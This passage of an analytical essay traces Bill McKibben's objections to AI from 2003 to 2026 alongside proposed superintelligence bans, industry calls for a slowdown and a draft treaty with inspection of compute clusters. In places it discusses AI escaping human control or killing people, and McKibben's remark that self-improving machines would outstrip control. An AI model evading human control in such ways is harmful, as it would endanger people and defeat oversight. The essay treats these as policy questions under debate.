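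Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, as any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also forbids any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors said that current models can do this, so the bill as written would probably outlaw the leading systems of 2026. That is a serious drafting problem for anyone who wants to ban only future AI, though some supporters of a halt may not mind.

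Between the bill's announcement and its introduction on 23 September, people inside the industry gave similar warnings. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Σγούρδου (2026) reported for HuffPost Greece, in *«Δεν θέλω να συμμετάσχω σε αυτό»*, that Coxon had recently joined about 1,000 AI researchers in calling for governments to coordinate internationally.

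The heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown by the middle of the month. May (2026), in *Why are the AI chiefs calling for a slowdown?*, found people in London's financial district speculating about their motives. Suspicion was reasonable, since a leading company can benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed creating a safety standards body, but Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, called the industry's pledge on pacing unenforceable.

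AI progress showed little sign of slowing by November. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. By then, Casar was planning a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at AI that designs better AI. Neither of Sanders's bills had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027.

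### Common ground with McKibben

These campaigners and McKibben all want people to decide early, because some steps are hard to undo. McKibben wanted people to refuse technologies before they existed. The Pro-Human declaration opposes development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". The case for deciding early is much stronger when the risk is extinction than when it is a loss of meaning. Extinction can't be undone, but people who found life with AI empty could in principle give some of it up, as the Amish have given up tractors. That would be hard if their employers and competitors had come to depend on AI.

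They also agree that a few companies should not decide for everyone. The pause letter objects to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders", and Sanders to leaving them to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In 2003 McKibben was more concerned about leaving them to scientists, but he too wanted voters to decide. This objection would apply to any company that changed everybody's life without asking, even if AI were not dangerous and did not drain life of meaning.

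McKibben had to go back to Ming China and samurai Japan for examples of restraint. The pause letter has a more recent one. A footnote lists human germline modification among the technologies that society has paused, so the restraint McKibben was asking for in 2003 had become a precedent for pausing AI. The institute's other main example is recombinant DNA. In the 1970s scientists halted some experiments with it, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975 and then went back to work. The institute credits this with huge progress in biotechnology, which presumably includes some of the genetic engineering that McKibben later wanted to stop.

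### Would the objection survive safe AI?

McKibben's objection to AI would still apply if researchers proved that AI would never kill anyone or escape human control, since he rejected nanotechnology even on the assumption that it was perfectly safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their reason for opposing AI. They think alignment is solvable in principle and hope enhanced researchers will eventually build a safe superintelligence. Such a proof would also remove Mowshowitz's stated objection and most of the pause letter's.

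Sanders's data-centre moratorium would also remain until Congress had dealt with jobs, wealth and electricity bills. But money and regulation could fix most of those problems, whereas paying McKibben's potato farmer a share of the profits would not give him back work that anyone needed. More oddly, the superintelligence bill's ban is permanent, so it would outlast its sponsors' main reason for it. Congress would have to repeal it, as with the absolute ban on germline therapy that Lander had suggested.

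The answers depend partly on what "safe" means. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence and loss of dignity among the dangers, along with extinction. If an AI that makes everyone's skills useless counts as unsafe, the risk argument and the meaning argument overlap. They are separate only if "safe" means just that people stay alive and in charge.

### Would China stop too?

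The main objection to a halt is that rivals, especially China, would carry on and gain a decisive lead. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That was a fair defence of a six-month pause, but it does not answer the objection to a halt lasting decades.

Advocates of a longer halt therefore want a treaty. Sanders compared it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). His data-centre bill would also stop exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Some company heads have said they would support a halt only if others joined it. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too.

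Yudkowsky and Soares think countries would join a ban out of self-interest. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no government would race to build something it expected to kill its own people. They concede that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. The concession matters because many people who take the risk seriously put it well below certainty. Hinton, whom the data-centre bill also quotes, has said 10 to 20 percent. With estimates like these, a treaty would depend less on fear and more on whether each country could check that the others had stopped.

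Checking compliance is easier than it was for the technologies that worried Joy, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to move large clusters into declared facilities, and would have to open suspected sites within 24 hours of a request for inspection. But the inspected country must approve the inspectors, which gives it a way to stall. Better methods could also let a small, hidden cluster do what once took a large one. The draft therefore also restricts some research, and inspectors might monitor where former AI researchers live and work. Joy, who wanted scientists to police themselves, did not propose such monitoring.

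Force is the last resort for enforcing the treaty. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one reader pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. China does have them, so an attack on a Chinese data centre could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

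The rivalry objection is even stronger against McKibben's original argument. A government that believes superintelligence would kill its own people has a selfish reason to stop, whatever its rivals do. But if a government expects AI to make its country rich and powerful, and the only drawback is that its citizens find less meaning in their work, it has a strong reason to continue.

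## What McKibben has said about AI since 2019

McKibben returned to the subject of *Enough* in 2019, a few months after the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His new book, *Falter: Has the Human Game Begun to Play Itself Out?*, deals first with climate change and then with AI and genetic engineering, which he thought could also end human life as people know it.

### The human game

McKibben uses "the human game" to mean everything people do, including religion, sport, dinner and Instagram. In *An Opening Note on Hope*, Macmillan's extract from the book, he says he calls it a game because it has no goal outside itself. People play it well when they create more dignity for one another, which he measures by things such as enough food, freedom from fear and useful work. They must also keep the game going and keep it human. He thinks climate change endangers the first of these aims and AI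 the second, "not through destruction but through substitution", since people may become obsolete.

The metaphor helps explain why McKibben is unmoved by the promise that AI will do things faster. On this view, human life has no final result that a machine could usefully reach sooner. A chess player who copies a computer's moves has stopped playing, however many games she wins. But many activities within the game do have goals outside themselves. A surgeon operates to cure the patient, and ought to step aside for a machine that does it better. McKibben's own measures of dignity include results of this kind, such as having enough to eat.

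John Foster's review of *Falter*, for the Green House think tank, makes McKibben's game metaphor more precise. Footballers who carried automatic weapons onto the pitch would no longer be playing football, and Foster agrees that people who handed most of their reasoning to machines and redesigned their genes would no longer be living in a human world. But he finds McKibben muddled about the rules, which McKibben at one point says don't exist. This is a real gap, because football has changed its rules many times and is still football, and people took up farming and writing without ceasing to be human. The metaphor therefore gives no way to tell which change would end the game.

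McKibben also concedes that people being born now will not mourn things they never knew. If he is right, AI could end the human game without anyone feeling the emptiness he predicted in *Enough*.

His view of where meaning comes from had also changed. In 2003 he had defended the individual as the last source of meaning, but by 2019 he was blaming "hyper-individualism" for much that had gone wrong. He told Heim (2019), in *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering*, that questions about being human come down to solidarity, which he also called love. This puts him much closer to the churches and unions behind the Pro-Human declaration, and makes his argument depend less on the example of marathons and more on people needing one another.

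### How seriously he took the risk in 2019

McKibben mostly declined to say whether AI might turn on people. In Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he said of the disaster scenarios, "Maybe they're true, maybe they're not." He thought that even AI that worked as intended would replace human beings as "the measure of meaning in the world". That October, in The Intercept's *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies...*, he said the disaster scenarios worried him less than the "more fundamental assault on human meaning and purpose". He ranked job losses lower still, telling Sierra in *Bill McKibben Talks About "Falter"* that people at least talked a little about unemployment, but not about the "almost philosophical danger" of a world in which being human is nothing special.

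He was not consistently agnostic. In the July interview with Heim he said that machines programmed to keep improving would soon outstrip people's ability to control them, and asked why anyone assumed they would have our best interests at heart. This is the core of the risk argument, and he made it almost four years before the pause letter. His evidence was weak. He cited a Microsoft chatbot that had picked up racism and misogyny from its users, but Microsoft was able to shut it down.

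McKibben wanted public discussion and a movement, and he spoke of regulating gene editing, but he did not ask anyone to give up AI in any of these interviews. He told The Intercept that climate change should come first because it "could make everything else moot". Still, he wanted resistance to the new technologies to start early, because the fossil fuel companies had shown how hard it is to control an industry once it is rich.

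### Joining the calls of 2023

Chatbots made McKibben more urgent about AI. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, a newsletter from late March 2023, he backed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter is dated 22 March, but Kahn (2023) reported it for *Fortune* on 29 March, and McKibben wrote that it had begun circulating "today". He went much further than the letter. He argued that people are already good enough, and so should try to "shut down this technology before it does deep damage" by whatever peaceful means they could.

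McKibben now gave extinction as one of his reasons. He had been following the journalist Ezra Klein, who had talked to many of the people building AI, and he reported that ten percent of them thought it might wipe out humanity. This appears to misstate a 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent. The actual finding is more alarming, because about half of the respondents gave a figure at least that high.

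McKibben then weighed the risk against the benefit that AI's supporters mentioned most often, which was working out protein structures so that companies can develop drugs sooner. He wrote that ordinary scientists could do the same in a generation or two. Some patients would die waiting, but he argued that "erring on the side of avoiding extinction seems mathematically sound". This argument holds only if the benefit and the risk come from the same technology. AlphaFold, the protein program from Google DeepMind, does one narrow job, and the pause letter would not have applied to it. Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would let researchers keep AlphaFold and stop the general-purpose models, so McKibben was asking those patients to give up more than the danger required.

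It is unclear whether McKibben signed the pause letter or the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. He endorsed the pause letter in the newsletter without saying whether he had signed it. The letter's early lists of signatories are unreliable because people maliciously added false names, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted.

McKibben signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories accept that the risk is real enough to deserve that priority, but they don't commit to a probability, a policy or a halt. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, and went on building more powerful systems. Signing still went further than McKibben had in 2019,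 when he said that such fears "may or may not be real". He signed even though the statement doesn't name climate change among its examples of comparable risks.

In March 2024, McKibben gave energy demand as another reason for restraint. In an essay that the news site Common Dreams republished, he wrote that in a rational world "we would put off scaling AI for now". The head of the utility NextEra had just forecast that American power demand would rise by 81 percent in five years, and McKibben thought nobody could build renewables fast enough to meet it. Demand has since grown far more slowly than forecast. He proposed a pause that would end when the climate emergency subsided, whether or not anyone had shown that AI was safe or that it left room for meaningful lives.

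### Data centres and climate in September 2026

Foster had called McKibben's remedies in *Falter*, solar panels and non-violent protest, "almost comically helpless". Solar panels were no answer to AI, and in 2019 protesters had no obvious target. By 2026 they could oppose data centres, which need land, electricity and usually the consent of a local council. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, his newsletter of 15 September, McKibben gave these protesters much of the credit for the AI companies' sudden interest in slowing down. Third Act, the group he founded for older activists, had joined them in many places. He also praised "the courage of a few kids in the AI industry", chiefly Jacob Coxon, and wrote that Sanders was perhaps "on to something" in calling for a moratorium.

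The newsletter includes a model speech for Democratic politicians, which starts from the claim that nobody asked for AI and that some of the world's richest people forced it on everyone else. That is a fair description of what happened to towns that tried to keep a data centre out, but much less so of chatbots, which enormous numbers of people use by choice. Foster made a related complaint about phones in his review of *Falter*, arguing that billionaires could not have done so much harm without a public addicted to what they sold. Campaigners against a data centre can blame a company, but campaigners against AI would also have to ask their neighbours, and often themselves, to stop using something they like.

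A week later McKibben defended the attention AI was getting. Aniket Shah, head of sustainability strategy at the bank Jefferies, had asked financiers not to let AI overshadow climate change, and said data centres were not among the five biggest drivers of emissions. Al Gore pointed out that uncovered landfills emit many times more than all AI data centres. "Fair enough," McKibben replied in *Hold my (warm) beer*, but he thought the two causes helped each other. Data centres took about 23 percent of retail electricity sales in Oregon in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had installed 59 gas turbines for a project in Tennessee without federal clean air permits, and anger about this had got people talking about air pollution again. He expected the record El Niño to keep climate change in the news anyway.

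McKibben also cited a study by two former Microsoft employees, who estimated that oil companies' use of AI to extract more oil and gas could cause 3.3 to 13.3 times the emissions of the data centres. If they are right, the biggest climate problem with AI is one use of it, which governments could ban while allowing the rest. Regulators could deal with the turbines by enforcing the permit rules. These problems are good reasons to restrain particular companies but, on Gore's figures, weak reasons to give up AI.

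### "Pull the plug"

McKibben's fullest recent statement on AI is in his newsletter of 6 October, *A human environmentalism*. He begins with what he calls pragmatic worries: pollution, electricity, jobs, and the chance that AI will kill most or all people. These together seem to him reason enough to "pull the plug on this technology", as far as anyone still can. He then turns to his main subject, the "attack, for lack of a better word, on meaning".

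McKibben introduces it through *The End of Nature*, his 1989 book on global warming. He argued there that by changing the weather, people leave no place wild and so deprive nature of the independence that gives it meaning. He now says the main reason to fight climate change is the harm to people and other species, and was never this loss of meaning, which accounts for "a sadness beneath the fear". He adds, "And for me the same with AI." Taken literally, this reverses what he said in 2019, because it makes the danger the main reason to stop AI and the loss of meaning secondary. He still gives the loss of meaning far more space.

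McKibben accepts the danger mostly because of what insiders say. In September he had quoted a senior Anthropic scientist who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He has long relied on climate scientists in the same way, but they can point to measured temperatures and well-tested physics. A figure like this is a personal judgement, and informed people differ enormously about it. Even so, his argument would hold with a far lower figure, because he considers anything that "realistically threatens the deaths of billions" unconscionable.

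### Cartoonists and mathematicians

McKibben illustrates the loss of meaning with what he calls the most trivial example he can think of. AI models had been producing imitation *New Yorker* cartoons and adding real cartoonists' signatures. Jason Adam Katzenstein, one of the magazine's cartoonists, complained that the purpose was "to deal a death blow to labor". McKibben agreed, but thought the deeper problem was that a delightful corner of human life was passing to something that wasn't human. He also refuses when software offers to write his letters, although he could send more of them that way, because "the point is the doing".

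But nobody is stopping the cartoonists from drawing. A court could punish the forged signatures and a fund could replace lost income, but neither could restore an audience that wants a joke from a particular person, as McKibben wanted one from his late friend Ed Koren. Just thinking of Koren could make him chuckle. So his example, like that of the potato farmer in 2003, is about being wanted, and "the doing" is the wrong name for it. Readers who loved Koren's cartoons might still want a person behind the joke. If so, the cartoonists would lose less than McKibben fears.

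McKibben quotes a joint letter in which prominent mathematicians protested the use of AI to solve problems in their field. They wrote that years of training had developed understanding and the ability to ask new questions, as well as producing answers. AI systems now produce the answers directly, and the mathematicians feared that people would lose sight of "what that work was meant to achieve in the first place".

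The mathematicians' argument differs slightly from McKibben's because they see a purpose in the work beyond doing it. They want people to understand mathematics and train others to understand it, and a proof that nobody can follow doesn't serve that purpose even if it is correct. An AI that explained its proofs well could resolve much of their complaint, and students might learn more from it than they do now. It would not satisfy McKibben, since reading an explanation of a theorem is a different experience from struggling for years to prove it.

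Many mathematicians would probably keep doing mathematics after machines had overtaken them, as chess players have kept playing. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and chess is still hugely popular. But nobody ever needed the result of a chess game, whereas mathematicians could tell themselves that if they didn't prove a theorem, perhaps nobody would. AI takes that thought away, and the popularity of chess is no reason to think they won't miss it.

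### Is it still relinquishment?

Joy wanted to give up technologies because they were too dangerous. McKibben now agrees that AI is too dangerous, so his case for stopping it is closer to relinquishment in Joy's sense than the case he made in 2003. "Pull the plug" is also a far stronger demand than the discussion he asked for in 2019. But it comes late, when AI has already been built and a large part of the public uses it. In 2003 he had counted it an advantage that there was nothing yet to dismantle.

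He may also accept something short of giving up AI. Common Dreams republished the October essay as *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*, with a summary, possibly written by an editor, that technology must be "set in service to humanity" or else "put in a box and contained". Strict enough containment could amount to relinquishment. Setting AI in service to humanity would not, and it fits badly with the rest of his argument, because people would probably ask a machine that served them perfectly to do more and more of the work that, in his view, gives their lives meaning.

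His newer reasons also leave room for compromise. Someone who objects to the gas turbines might accept solar-powered data centres, and someone who objects to Musk might accept publicly owned AI. McKibben has many more allies than he had in 2003 now that his case includes energy, jobs and concentrated power, but some of them would settle for much less than giving up AI.

McKibben has not made AI his main cause either. He called the October essay a digression he would not repeat often, and most of the dozen newsletters listed in *The Crucial Years* between 1 September and 22 October 2026 have titles about climate, energy or elections. On 23 November, after the UN climate talks in Turkey collapsed, he published *Switch to the Sun*, a manifesto for replacing fossil fuels as fast as possible. It opens with his "cold fury" at that morning's news about Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chipmaker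 Nvidia. He took this news as a sign that only wealth counts in America, and then turned to solar panels.
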